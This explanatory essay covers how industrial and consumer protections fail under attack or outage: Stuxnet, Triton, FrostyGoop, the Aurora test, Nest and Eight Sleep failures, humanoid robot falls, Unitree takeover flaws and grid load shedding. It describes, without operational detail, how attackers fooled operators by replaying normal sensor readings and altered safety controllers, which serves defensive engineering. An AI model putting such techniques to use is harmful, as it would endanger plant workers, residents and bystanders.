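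The design assumed that a relay would always protect the generator, but in the attack the same kind of device that should have blocked a bad connection made it. Generator protection also has to tolerate brief disturbances, because a generator that disconnected at every flicker would be useless. The attack did its damage within that tolerance, and none of this generator's protections stopped it.

The test showed that commands alone can break heavy machinery, but it covered one machine, which the testers had permission to reach and whose protection they knew. It did not measure how many generators have a relay that an outsider can reach. Owners can reduce the risk with a separate relay that has no network connection and blocks quick reconnection.

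A separate protective device can still be bypassed if other equipment is wired to it. Energy Central's *Catastrophic Generation Event Analysis* describes an accident at a gas-turbine plant that involved no intruder. Engineers were testing a new generator breaker while a fault recorder monitored the output of the synchronism-check relay. The recorder's input short-circuited and fed current straight to the coil that closes the breaker, so the breaker closed out of step. Other protective relays then opened the switchyard breakers and isolated the plant. The bypass involved only ordinary hardware and ran through a device added to monitor the protection.

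### Stuxnet: normal readings during an attack

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, attacked the gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Each centrifuge has a thin rotor that spins tens of thousands of times a minute. Iran's IR-1 model broke often, so a protection system isolated failing machines while the others in the same cascade, or linked group, kept running.

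According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*, the system relied mainly on a vibration sensor on each centrifuge. When vibration passed a limit, valves had to cut off that centrifuge within milliseconds, or its crash would send a pressure pulse down the cascade and destroy more machines.

An early version of Stuxnet attacked centrifuges through their protection system. It closed 330 of the system's valves, three on each of 110 centrifuges, so that gas built up inside. *To Kill a Centrifuge*, by the control-systems consultant Langner (2013), describes how the software recorded normal sensor readings beforehand and replayed them during the attack. The plant's control program kept running, and both it and the operators received the false readings.

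A later version changed the speed of the motors. It raised the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, increasing the stress in them by about 80%. At other times it slowed them almost to a stop and then sped them up again. Rotors of this type resonate at certain speeds in between, and they can crack each time they pass through those speeds.

The extent of the damage is less certain. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) concluded that Stuxnet could have caused the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges over a few months around the end of 2009, because the number exceeded even the IR-1's usual breakage. Some of those centrifuges would have broken without Stuxnet.

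The plant's engineers had assumed that their sensors and controllers could fail but would not be rigged to give false information. They had also kept the plant off the internet. Very little of this protection worked, and the attackers' restraint probably limited the damage more than any protective device did. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack and disguising the damage as poor reliability. Langner (2013) also thinks that nobody would have discovered the attack on the protection system without the later, cruder version.

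Sabotage that looks like ordinary failure can mislead anyone who argues from a safety record. A maintenance log at Natanz would have shown unreliable centrifuges, and an engineer calculating failure rates from it would have counted the sabotage as wear.

An overspeed trip with its own sensor, wired directly to the motor's power, would have stopped the run at 84,600 revolutions per minute. It would not have stopped the slowdowns, because a centrifuge passes through the same dangerous speeds in every normal start and stop. A protective device for that hazard would have to limit how often the speed changes. Some modern drives offer a related function, safely limited speed, whose settings can have their own password even where anyone on the network can change the ordinary settings. This separation helps, but the limit is still software inside the drive.

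### Triton: three processors that disagreed

In 2017 intruders used malicious software now called Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were Triconex models made by Schneider Electric. In normal operation such a controller only monitors the plant. If pressure or temperature passes a limit, it closes valves and shuts the process down. It has three processors that run the same program and vote, so one faulty processor cannot cause a wrong decision.

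Schneider Electric's *What is a safety instrumented system?* (2024) reports that Triconex controllers have run for more than a billion safe operating hours, or about 114,000 years, without a known dangerous failure on demand. If each system had to act once every ten years, together they faced about 11,400 demands, and the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure per demand is about 1 in 3,800. SIL 3, the level for which Schneider Electric sells these controllers, allows fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. The record therefore seems to support the SIL 3 rating for ordinary faults, if the guess about demands is right and the company heard about every failure.

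The intruders got control of a computer on the safety controllers' network and used it to load their own code, although the plant had assumed that only its own engineers could change the safety program. Each controller has a physical key that sets whether it accepts new programs, and staff had left the key in the position that allows them. Even a correctly turned key would have been weaker protection than it appears, because the controller's software reads the key's position and determines the response.

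In August 2017 the added code failed a check in which the three processors compare what they are running. The controllers treated the mismatch as a fault and shut the plant down. Nobody was hurt. Technicians had blamed an earlier shutdown, in June, on a mechanical fault, so here too an attack was at first mistaken for unreliable equipment.

Shutting down when in doubt was the right design, and it worked against a cause its designers probably never considered. Control Global reported that a speaker at a Schneider conference session called the attack unsuccessful and pointed out that the system was 17 years old.

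The outcome is weaker evidence about security, because the check only detects disagreement between processors. Code that loaded identically into all three would presumably have passed. Triplication protects against one processor failing at random, but a program that reaches all three is a common-cause failure. The intruders may have wanted a shutdown, or they may have been preparing to disable the protection before attacking the process. In the second case, the plant's relief valves would have been the next protection, and the attack never tested them.

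### Counting only what an intruder cannot reach

The attacker could reach the Aurora relay, the Natanz valves and the Triconex controllers. These protective devices were not badly made, and a digital relay is usually more accurate than the mechanical one it replaced. But a device protects against a given cause only if that cause cannot also disable it. No message can change the speed at which a bolt in a turbine shaft trips, and the hard-wired interlocks of the Therac-20 worked because software could not change them either.

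Safety engineers can include the possibility of altered safety controls in their calculations. Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, reviewed six standard methods for the US Department of Energy and found that all assume nobody can alter the safety controls. One of them, layers of protection analysis, multiplies how often a dangerous event starts by the chance that each independent protection fails to stop it.

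Suppose a control fault lets the pressure in a vessel rise once in ten years. Operators miss the alarm one time in 10, the safety controller fails one time in 1,000 and the relief valve fails one time in 100. All three protections should then fail together once in a million pressure rises, and the vessel should burst about once in ten million years. Now suppose an intruder can use the plant's network to cause the pressure rise, silence the alarm and disable the safety controller. Only the relief valve remains, so one attack in 100 bursts the vessel.

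Wright and colleagues recommend giving a safeguard "no or low credit" if an attacker can reach it, because its reliability data do not apply to a digital attack. Failure probabilities remain valid for safeguards beyond the attacker's reach, such as a relief valve. Wright and colleagues also advise analysts to ask whether an attack is feasible rather than estimate how likely it is, since attackers choose their targets and do not follow a failure rate.

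Giving a safety controller no credit against attackers is probably too harsh in some cases. The attackers who used Triton could reach the plant's safety controllers, which still shut the plant down, and many intruders lack the skill to alter a safety program without causing a shutdown. But one lucky outcome does not justify using the 1 in 1,000 failure probability that applies to ordinary faults.

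The review also found gaps in newer methods. One method, developed for the nuclear industry, does consider attackers but still relies on past failure data. The method based on Leveson's system theory matched seven of the laboratory's twelve design principles, more than any other method, but gives no explicit guidance on attackers.

### One network for control and safety

Plants originally kept control and safety systems apart. According to the 61508 Association (2023), designers first connected the two with a simple serial link, then put them on a common network, and later gave them a common engineering workstation. Some designs now run both in the same controller. All of these arrangements come with independent certification to IEC 61508, so a buyer cannot tell from the certificate how exposed the safety functions are.

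Nobody seems to have published a count of how common each arrangement is. In *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*, Jamal and Daniels, two control engineers working in Saudi industry, describe a trend towards integration over the previous decade, driven by lower cost and easier use. Suppliers encourage integration. ABB Review describes a safety system that shares a processing unit with the ordinary control system, and Prosak and Dornan (2024), in *Another Silo Down*, argue for a common platform on behalf of the American supplier Rockwell Automation. In many recent plants, the safety and control systems probably share at least a network.

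The arguments for sharing are partly about safety. Operators are less likely to miss an alarm when they watch one screen instead of two. After a shutdown, engineers can compare the control and safety records directly instead of piecing the sequence together. Jamal and Daniels also list ways isolation can backfire. Staff still have to move data and updates in and out, usually on USB drives, which are hard to protect. People also tend to stop maintaining the security of an isolated system.

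Control Engineering's *Sustainable cybersecurity architecture for safety instrumented systems* takes the suppliers' side, arguing that separate, linked and integrated systems can all be made secure if the owner plans for security and maintains it. This may be true of a well-run plant, but the argument depends on owners doing that work, and the owners of the supermarket controllers failed to do it in a much simpler setting.

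Leveson (2019) is much more sceptical, arguing in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that only the most basic security techniques, such as physically isolating critical systems, have been highly successful. Stuxnet is a counterexample, since it entered an isolated plant with the unwitting help of its workers. Isolation still made that attack slow and expensive. An intruder can attack very few plants if each attack requires an insider and a rehearsal on real centrifuges, but can attack hundreds in a night through exposed web pages.

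### Cyber-informed engineering

Idaho National Laboratory, where the Aurora test took place, now runs a cyber-informed engineering programme with funding from the US Department of Energy. The programme assumes that a determined intruder will eventually get in. Virginia Wright, the programme's manager, and a colleague told Industrial Cyber that security measures alone cannot stop skilled and well-funded attackers. Engineers therefore work out the worst an attacker could do with control of every computer on site, then change the machinery to limit the damage.

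Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, sort the physical controls into three kinds. An engineer can replace a digital function with a physical one, add a physical device that works alongside the digital one, or set a physical limit just outside the software's limits. A mechanical overspeed trip set slightly above the software's speed limit would be an example of the last kind.

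Most of the worked examples concern water pumps. Lampe and Wright (2024), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides*, imagine a pumping station monitored and controlled through a cloud service. The supplier is reputable, the traffic is encrypted and the usual security checks find nothing wrong. In their scenario, an attacker who gets through anyway and switches the pumps on and off rapidly wrecks them and causes an 18-month outage. The remedy is a timer relay with no network connection, which makes each pump wait before restarting. The designers in the example had also chosen a plain on-off relay over a networked drive because the pumps needed only one speed.

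*Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Enterprise Risk Management* (Ohrt, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional utility serving 500,000 people. When a well pump stops, water falling back down the pipe can spin it backwards, and a restart at that moment can shear the impeller off its shaft. The older wells had a hard-wired timer relay to prevent this, but the newer wells relied on a few lines in the controller's program. Staff discovered the change in a review and fitted the relays again before anyone was hurt. AECL made the same substitution when it left the Therac-20's interlocks out of the Therac-25, and people were hurt before it was reversed.

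The fictional utility also has a float that stops a sewage pump before it runs dry, regardless of the level sensor's reading. The American Public Works Association (APWA) gives the example of a wired pressure switch after each pump to protect the water main, much like the high-pressure switch on a refrigeration compressor.

The programme has grown since 2025. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* introduces a database of engineered controls, whose data the laboratory issued in January 2026. Lampe (2026), in *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering*, told an audience at the US standards agency NIST in May that NIST's catalogue of security controls is missing such measures. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, describes a related method that helps utilities find their most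 essential processes and protect those first.

Idaho has gone furthest in funding cyber-informed engineering. *Securing water systems against cyber-threats* (Menser, 2025) reports that the state now gives water projects a better chance of a grant if they include it, and that 45% of respondents to its call said they would. That figure reflects only applicants' interest in scoring better on a grant application.

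There is little evidence that the method reduces harm. The pump cases are invented, and no published study compares attacked sites that have such controls with attacked sites that don't. The closest real case is the water authority at Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where a group calling itself Cyber Av3ngers shut down part of the water system in November 2023 and staff kept the water flowing by hand. Menser notes that this was possible because most American water systems are decades old and still have analogue equipment. An upgrade could remove that fallback.

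### Cost, old equipment and limits that nobody can wire

Ohrt and colleagues give a formula for weighing benefits against costs but no figures to put in it. Their example of a fictional utility assumes that an attack is certain, which makes almost any protection look worthwhile. A timer relay is worthwhile even under more cautious assumptions. If it costs $500 to buy and fit, and losing the pump would cost $2 million, it pays for itself as long as the chance of such an attack over the relay's life exceeds 1 in 4,000.

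Replacing a drive with a plain starter can waste a lot of energy. Suppose a pump draws 100 kilowatts at full speed and has to deliver 80% of its full flow on average. If pipe friction is the only resistance, power rises with the cube of speed, so a drive could run the pump steadily at 80% speed on about 51 kilowatts. A plain starter would run it at full power 80% of the time, averaging 80 kilowatts and using about 250,000 kilowatt-hours more a year. Drives save much less on pumps that mainly lift water uphill, but many motors have drives for good reason. Lampe and Gold suggest a compromise, a drive whose settings someone can change only with switches on the unit itself.

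*Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (Culler, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) lists lower lifetime cost among the method's benefits. That is plausible for new designs, where a relay is easy to add. But Andrew Ohrt, a water specialist who works with the laboratory, told Menser that few water systems are built new and most projects replace parts of old ones. He estimates that 80% of the necessary changes are fairly simple. Lampe and Gold concede that physical controls scale poorly because engineers design each one for a particular situation. Adding relays to ten thousand pumps also requires a visit to each pump, whereas a software update can reach them all overnight.

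Relays also need testing afterwards, because a timer that sits idle for years can fail unnoticed. If such a relay fails once in 100 years on average and an electrician tests it every ten years, it will be out of action about 5% of the time. Yearly tests would cut that to about 0.5%. A physical limit also stays where someone set it when the process changes, and staff are tempted to bypass a limit that keeps stopping a healthy plant.

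Some protections cannot easily be provided by physical means alone. Calculating the temperature inside a large winding, recognising a failing bearing from its vibration and comparing two voltages before closing a breaker all need electronics, and the best versions need software. For these, the practical aim is a device that runs its own program, uses its own sensors and has no network connection. Such a device can still contain design errors or arrive from the factory already compromised, but an intruder elsewhere in the plant cannot rewrite its program. The drawback is that the owner cannot update it remotely.

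Limiting what a machine can do also doesn't prevent damage caused by the machine doing nothing. The timer relay in the pumping station prevents rapid switching, but an intruder can still turn every pump off. In that case, Lampe and Wright plan to run the station by hand, under a contract that supplies staff for up to two weeks, and to find emergency staff if manual operation is needed for longer.

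## Machines for which switching off is not safe: heating systems and legged robots

Losing power or control is itself a hazard in a heated building in winter or in a robot that balances on two legs, although appliance engineers usually treat power off as the safe state. A water utility that loses its pumps can send staff to run them by hand. Few households have a plan like that for their heating, and a person standing next to a falling robot has no time to make one.

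### A thermostat with a flat battery

In December 2015 Nest, a maker of connected thermostats, sent its customers a firmware update with a fault that drained the thermostat's battery. Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016) reports that Nest's co-founder Matt Rogers confirmed to the New York Times that the fault did not appear until January. Nick Bilton, who wrote for that newspaper, had set his heating to 70 °F (21 °C) overnight. In a column reprinted as NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, he describes waking at 4 a.m. to a crying baby, a bedroom at 64 °F (18 °C) and a dead thermostat.

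The thermostat starts the boiler or furnace by closing a switch between low-voltage wires. Its electronics run on a battery that recharges from the same wires. When the battery is flat, the switch stays open and the house gets no heat, even if the boiler and all its safety devices are working. The Eclectic Light Company's *IoT* (2016) points out that any failure in the thermostat stops the whole heating system, and criticises Nest for sending out the update in midwinter.

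A laboratory testing for fire and shock hazards would not have objected to this failure, because it turned the heating off. Such tests leave out the dependency between the battery and the power-management software, which Nest could change in every home at once. A trial of the update in a few thousand homes might not have caught the fault either, since it took weeks to appear.

It is unclear how many homes went cold. Bilton wrote of "an untold number of customers", while Higginbotham counted Bilton among "a select few" in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues* (2016). Nest told customers to restart the thermostat by hand and then issued corrected software. According to International Business Times UK's *Nest not working*, Nest said this solved the problem for 99.5% of affected owners. The Eclectic Light Company understood the figure to mean 99.5% of all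 users, which would leave 5,000 homes in every million still at risk.

The manual restart was a fallback, but it needed somebody at home. An unheated house loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Suppose this difference shrinks to 37% of its starting value in 40 hours, and it is 20 °C indoors and −10 °C outdoors when the heating stops. The house will be at about 15 °C after eight hours and at 0 °C, when pipes start to burst, after about 44. A healthy adult has plenty of time to act. A baby or a frail person living alone may be in danger much sooner, and in an empty house nobody can restart the heating.

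Heating installers have long dealt with this problem by fitting a frost thermostat, a mechanical switch that closes when a room falls to perhaps 5 °C. They wire it in parallel with the main thermostat, so either device can start the boiler. A thermal cut-out is wired in series with the heater, so it can stop the heater but never start it. A frost thermostat could stick and leave the heating on, so the boiler still needs its own overheat cut-out in series with both thermostats. With this arrangement, Bilton's fault would have left the house cold but would not have burst the pipes.

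### Two days without heat in Lviv

District heating can cause the same problem in many buildings at once, because a central plant sends hot water to all of them through pipes. Electronic controllers regulate how much heat each part of the network gets. Late on 22 January 2024, intruders attacked the controllers of a district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, when it was below freezing outside. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) report in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, written for the security company Dragos, that the plant supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and that recovery took almost two days.

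Ukraine's security service, which had shared details of the attack with Dragos, gave The Record a milder account, saying that more than 600 "households" lost heat and hot water and that the company quickly restored both. Local media reported that the failure was in a district of around 100,000 people. If each apartment building there has 60 flats with 2.5 people in each, 600 buildings would house 90,000 people, so the Dragos figure fits much better. "Households" may be a poor translation of a word for residential buildings.

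The intruders may have been inside the company's network since April 2023. The company had not adequately separated its servers from its heating controllers, so the intruders could send commands directly to the controllers in a message format that industry has used since 1979. Graham and colleagues judge that the intruders used a program now called FrostyGoop. The intruders replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the company relied on, so its staff could no longer see what the system was doing. They also made the controllers report false measurements, and the heating then ran incorrectly. For example, if a controller's reading of the water temperature is too high, it will send out too little heat.

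A product test might disconnect a temperature sensor to see what the controller does, but it would not normally cover somebody falsifying the readings of working sensors in many controllers on one evening. The operators at Natanz had the same problem when Stuxnet replayed normal readings. A list of approved firmware would not have helped much, because the version the intruders installed was presumably a genuine release that had passed the maker's tests when it was new. Overheat protection in the network would not have been triggered either, because the water was too cold.

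The intruders did not try to destroy the controllers, which probably shortened the repair. Graham and colleagues do not describe any fallback that kept the buildings warm during the repair. A valve that a worker can set by hand, next to a thermometer that needs no electronics, would provide one. If each of 600 buildings needed a half-hour visit, twenty workers who knew where the valves were could reach them all in 15 hours of work. The house in the example above would be at about 11 °C by then, unpleasant but well above freezing, and large apartment blocks cool more slowly than houses.

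Dragos counted more than 46,000 industrial devices worldwide that were reachable from the internet and used the same message format as those in Lviv.

### Beds that needed a data centre

The American company Eight Sleep sells an internet-connected system that heats and cools a mattress and can raise the sleeper's back or legs. At around 3 a.m. in New York on 20 October 2025, a large group of Amazon's data centres failed, and with it the servers that the beds relied on. Nobody had attacked the beds, but according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*, some owners were left with the heat turned up high and others sitting upright, and one woman unplugged her bed.

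The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* records that the beds reportedly depended on cloud software to regulate their temperature and kept their previous settings when they lost contact with it. Programmers at the English chemical plant had chosen much the same rule. Holding the last setting works well for an interruption of a few seconds, but it can leave somebody lying all night on a mattress that was meant to be hot for only twenty minutes. A better default would hold the setting briefly and then let the temperature drift to neutral. The raised base is harder to handle and needs a button, because a bed that lowers itself without warning could trap a hand or a pet.

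Every owner could still unplug the bed, which removes the heat but usually leaves a motorised base where it is. Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised the same day, and on the Tuesday the company began to send out an "outage mode", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025). This mode lets owners use their phones over Bluetooth to switch the bed on or off, change the temperature and flatten the base.

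The company could start doing this within a day, which suggests that the beds already had all the hardware they needed. The evidence that the mode works is the company's own description, and nobody seems to have published a test of it with the servers switched off. A laboratory could easily run such a test by blocking a product's internet connection at the worst moment, for instance with the heat at maximum, and measuring what the product does over the next eight hours.

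### Why a robot falls when its motors stop

In the heating cases, people had hours to find a fallback. A legged robot allows roughly a second.

A robot standing on two feet stays up only while its centre of mass is above the area its feet cover. Walking repeatedly moves the centre of mass outside that area, and each step catches the body. Motors drive these movements and hold the knees and hips against gravity. If the motors lose power and the joints go limp, the legs fold and the body can drop 80 centimetres in about 0.4 seconds. If brakes lock the joints instead, a robot stopped in mid-step will topple, its lean roughly doubling every quarter of a second until it hits the floor.

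Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, report the work of a study group at the IEEE, an international engineering association. The group collected data on more than 160 models of humanoid robot, which average 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight. A robot of that size releases about 500 joules when it falls over, as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from ten metres. Prather and Keller warn that a falling robot could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person.

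The group also found that existing robot safety standards rest on an unwritten assumption that the robot's base is fixed to the floor or cannot easily tip over. A factory arm is in a conventional safe state when its joints are braked and its power is off, but a humanoid in the same condition may fall on somebody.

The simplest emergency stop, the large red button on most industrial machines, removes power at once, as safe torque off does in a motor drive. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written by a supplier, notes that if a walking robot loses power this way, its fall could be more dangerous than whatever made somebody press the button. The button on a walking robot therefore has to start a program that slows the robot, puts both feet on the ground and brings it to a stable posture.

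That program needs a charged battery, working motors, balance sensors and a computer. It relies on nearly all the same parts as the software that makes the robot walk, so it isn't independent protection like a heater's cut-out.

Heavy machinery offers a partial solution, in which a drive first brakes the motor and a separate timer then cuts the power whether or not the drive has worked. On a robot, the button could start the stopping program and an independent timer could cut the power five seconds later. The robot would be sitting or squatting by then if the program had worked, and would fall if it had not. Faulty or hostile software could keep the robot moving for at most five seconds after the button was pressed.

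In May 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, said at a trade show that the industry lacked even a basic version, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*. Agility, the American maker of the humanoid robot Digit, added an emergency stop and other safety features to the robot that year, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

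### Testing whether a robot can stop

A stopping program also has to work from whatever position the robot is in. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this at Carnegie Mellon University with the German engineering company Siemens. They call a state of the robot stoppable if the stopping program, starting from that state, has more than a chosen probability of bringing the robot to a stable standing pose within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint bent too far.

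Their robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it across a room and put it down. The researchers recorded its state at many moments, loaded each state into a simulator and ran the stopping program from there. In simulated runs that they sampled evenly, stopping at about 28% of the moments caused a collision or a fall.

The figure is so high partly because the stopping program used no information about the robot's surroundings. It always moved the arms to the same pose, and most failures happened when the feet were still and the upper body hit something. A program that took account of the conveyor would do better. Because most failures were collisions of this kind, the experiment provides much more evidence about arms hitting objects than about falls.

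The team then trained a neural network to predict, moment by moment, whether a stop would succeed. The network could warn the operator or trigger the stop before stopping became unsafe. Adjusting its threshold makes it more or less cautious, as these simulation results show.

| Setting | Unsafe moments it recognised | Safe moments it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Cautious | 96.5% | 88.3% |
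| Balanced | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Least cautious | 81.5% | 98.9% |

At the most cautious setting, the network wrongly flagged 38% of safe moments. A robot that stopped at every flag would get little work done, and its owner would be tempted to switch the monitor off.

On five new runs by the physical robot, the network recognised 94.1% of unsafe moments and 70% of safe ones. The robot's movements were real, but the researchers used the simulator to work out how each stop would have ended. That was sensible, because a failed stop could wreck the robot, but the 94.1% therefore measures agreement with a simulator.

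Sun and colleagues argue that the network satisfies SIL 2 at a setting where it detects more than 99% of unsafe moments. For a protective function that acts only occasionally, SIL 2 allows fewer than one failure in 100 demands. Their argument is too generous, because the 99% figure comes from simulation, and on the recorded runs the network missed about 6 unsafe moments in 100. A safety integrity level also covers hardware faults and how engineers developed the software. Even a correct warning that the robot cannot stop safely does not give it a safe way to stop.

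The network also recognised fewer unsafe moments when the simulated floor gripped more strongly, 74.7% instead of 88.8%, because a robot that stops abruptly on a grippy floor tends to tip over its own feet. Changing the joints' damping made almost no difference. The network's record on a polished factory floor might therefore be poor evidence of its performance on carpet.

### How far the standards have gone

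The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO (2025) published a new edition of Part 1 in February 2025. The final draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2024), includes clauses on loss of power, holding position, emergency stops, cybersecurity and limits on force. American standards bodies have adopted the new edition, and ANSI, which coordinates US standards, says it brings cyber threats into safety planning.

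The edition also includes the term "monitored standstill" for a stop in which the robot keeps its power while a safety function checks that it does not move. Standards writers have so far accepted a safe state with the power on, at least for arms. But a standing humanoid constantly makes small corrections to keep its balance, so a monitor that treated any movement as a fault would trip almost immediately.

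ISO 10218 still suits fixed arms much better than walking robots. According to The Robot Report, the American edition now includes the older guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, which limits how hard a robot may press or strike a person. Prather and Keller explain that engineers derived those limits for single arms on stable bases, and nobody knows what they should be for humanoids. They also doubt that failures per hour is the right measure of balance. A robot may fall with every component working, because it stepped on a cable, so they prefer to measure how often it succeeds at particular tasks in particular conditions. When they wrote, there was no standard test of humanoid balance.

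A new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill part of this gap. It covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the committee, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is due around the middle of 2028.

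The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it will not cover household robots. A separate standard for service robots, including those for personal use, was in its final approval phase in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. Under the 2014 edition it replaces, makers are to minimise the risk of the robot falling over, but Prather and Keller note that the edition refers them to wheelchair stability tests.

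China has moved faster, with a 2026 framework for humanoids that requires an emergency stop, limits on force and a predictable response to failure, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). A robot that loses its connection must go to a safe state, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms. Freezing is safe for a robot with both feet down and its balance software still running, but a robot that freezes in mid-step is in the locked pose that the IEEE group considers unstable. The rule's effect on safety therefore depends heavily on how testers interpret "freezing".

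### Unitree's robots and two sets of flaws

An intruder can interrupt the software that keeps a legged robot from falling. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two four-legged and two humanoid robots made by Unitree, including the G1. The flaw was in the Bluetooth link that owners use to connect a new robot to Wi-Fi, and exploiting it relied on encryption keys built into the firmware. Anyone within radio range could take complete control of a robot, which could in principle then take over others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

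Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after they went public, Unitree said that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". One robot security specialist advised owners to keep the robots on isolated Wi-Fi networks and turn Bluetooth off until the fixes arrived.

The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot. A restart is the mildest thing an intruder could do to a fan heater or a thermostat, but it would make a standing humanoid fall if it interrupted the software that keeps the robot balanced. Makris was also worried about a British police force that had begun testing one of the four-legged models, which can fall too, though from a lower height.

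In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new way to take over a G1 from within Bluetooth range. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could disable collision detection and other safety checks on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). Laflamme showed the attack spreading between two robots in one room, so how far it would spread in a warehouse full of them is unknown. Neither disclosure reported an injury or an attack by criminals.

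Unitree responded much better the second time. It paid Laflamme $5,000, and by 6 August it had blocked one essential step of the attack by changing its servers, which had been giving out a robot's key without checking who owned the robot. The remaining flaws are in the firmware and will take longer to fix. The connection that helped the intruder also let Unitree protect every G1 at once, without any work by the owners, whereas the supermarkets had left an available update uninstalled for more than a year.

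### Designing for a machine that must not just stop

Defenders of the older engineering can reply that ordinary design can handle all of these hazards. A heating system can hold a default temperature without a connection. A robot can lower itself before its power goes off, and its maker can limit its speed, force and weight.

The heating measures are the best established. Frost thermostats use the same kind of mechanical switch as a cut-out, and supermarket case controllers already run cabinets without a network. It is unclear whether makers and installers include such a default, since the electrical tests do not require it.

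There is much less evidence for controlled lowering. The stopping program that Sun and colleagues used brings the G1 to a standing pose, from which it would still fall if the battery failed. Prather and Keller propose tests that deliberately unbalance a robot and measure how hard it lands. They also suggest that a robot near a person should take a pose from which it would fall away from that person. Neither proposal has published results.

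Limits on force have a longer history, but only on fixed arms. Limiting a legged robot's motors doesn't reduce the force of a fall, which comes from gravity, and better testing won't change that. Software limits on speed and force also give little protection against somebody who controls the software, as Laflamme's warning about collision detection shows. Motors too weak to crush a hand would be a better limit, because nobody can change them over Bluetooth.

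Weight and height are also limits of that kind. *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* reports the views of Rodney Brooks, the roboticist behind the Roomba, who was "way too close" to a Digit when it fell several years ago. According to the article, a full-size humanoid falls with eight times the energy of a half-size one. Eight is the ratio of their weights if every dimension doubles, but the larger robot also falls twice as far, so the energy ratio should be nearer sixteen. By this reasoning, a half-size version of the average humanoid would weigh about 8 kilograms and fall with about 30 joules instead of 500. But it could not reach a kitchen shelf, and the main argument for building humanoids is that they can reach the places people reach.

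Some humanoids have a wheeled base instead of legs. If the base is wide and heavy enough to stand without active control, cutting power is safe and an ordinary emergency stop works. These robots cannot climb stairs, but that hardly matters for much warehouse work.

For now, makers rely mostly on keeping people away from the robots. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has said that all humanoids have to work inside cells that separate them from people, according to OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*. The IEEE group gives the example of a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, which is about 8 square metres for an average humanoid standing still. A factory can spare that much floor, but it would take up the whole kitchen in many homes.

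Agility aims to start selling robots that can work close to people in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. That is more than a year before ISO 25785-1 is due, so the first customers will probably have to rely on Agility's own tests.

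## Air conditioners and water heaters switched on all at once

Connected appliances can do harm together even when each one works normally. An air conditioner that starts on command stays within its rating, so its fuses and cut-outs don't trip, and a laboratory test would find no fault. But if an intruder starts several hundred thousand of them in the same second, the electricity grid is at risk.

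Grid operators rely on people using their appliances more or less independently. Suppose a million air conditioners draw 1 kilowatt each and run half the time, each on its own schedule. Together they draw 500 megawatts on average, and 95% of the time the total stays within about 1 megawatt of that. In practice, hot weather makes them run at the same time, but operators can forecast the weather. A single command that starts the idle half adds 500 megawatts without warning. The command is a common cause, like the flaw that affects every thermostat at once, except that no appliance is faulty.

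### Frequency, reserves and load shedding

Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. This frequency follows the speed of the generators in power stations. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Their momentum covers the gap for a few seconds, until reserves, mostly generators and batteries that operators keep ready, respond automatically. Operators plan for the grid to survive the loss of any one component, including the largest generator, a rule called the N-1 criterion.

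If the reserves are too small, relays automatically cut off blocks of customers until demand matches supply again, which is called load shedding. In Texas they cut 5% of the load when the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz, a total of 15% at 58.9 Hz and a total of 25% at 58.3 Hz. If the frequency keeps falling, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and can black out the whole grid. Like a thermal cut-out, load shedding responds to a physical quantity, whatever caused it to change.

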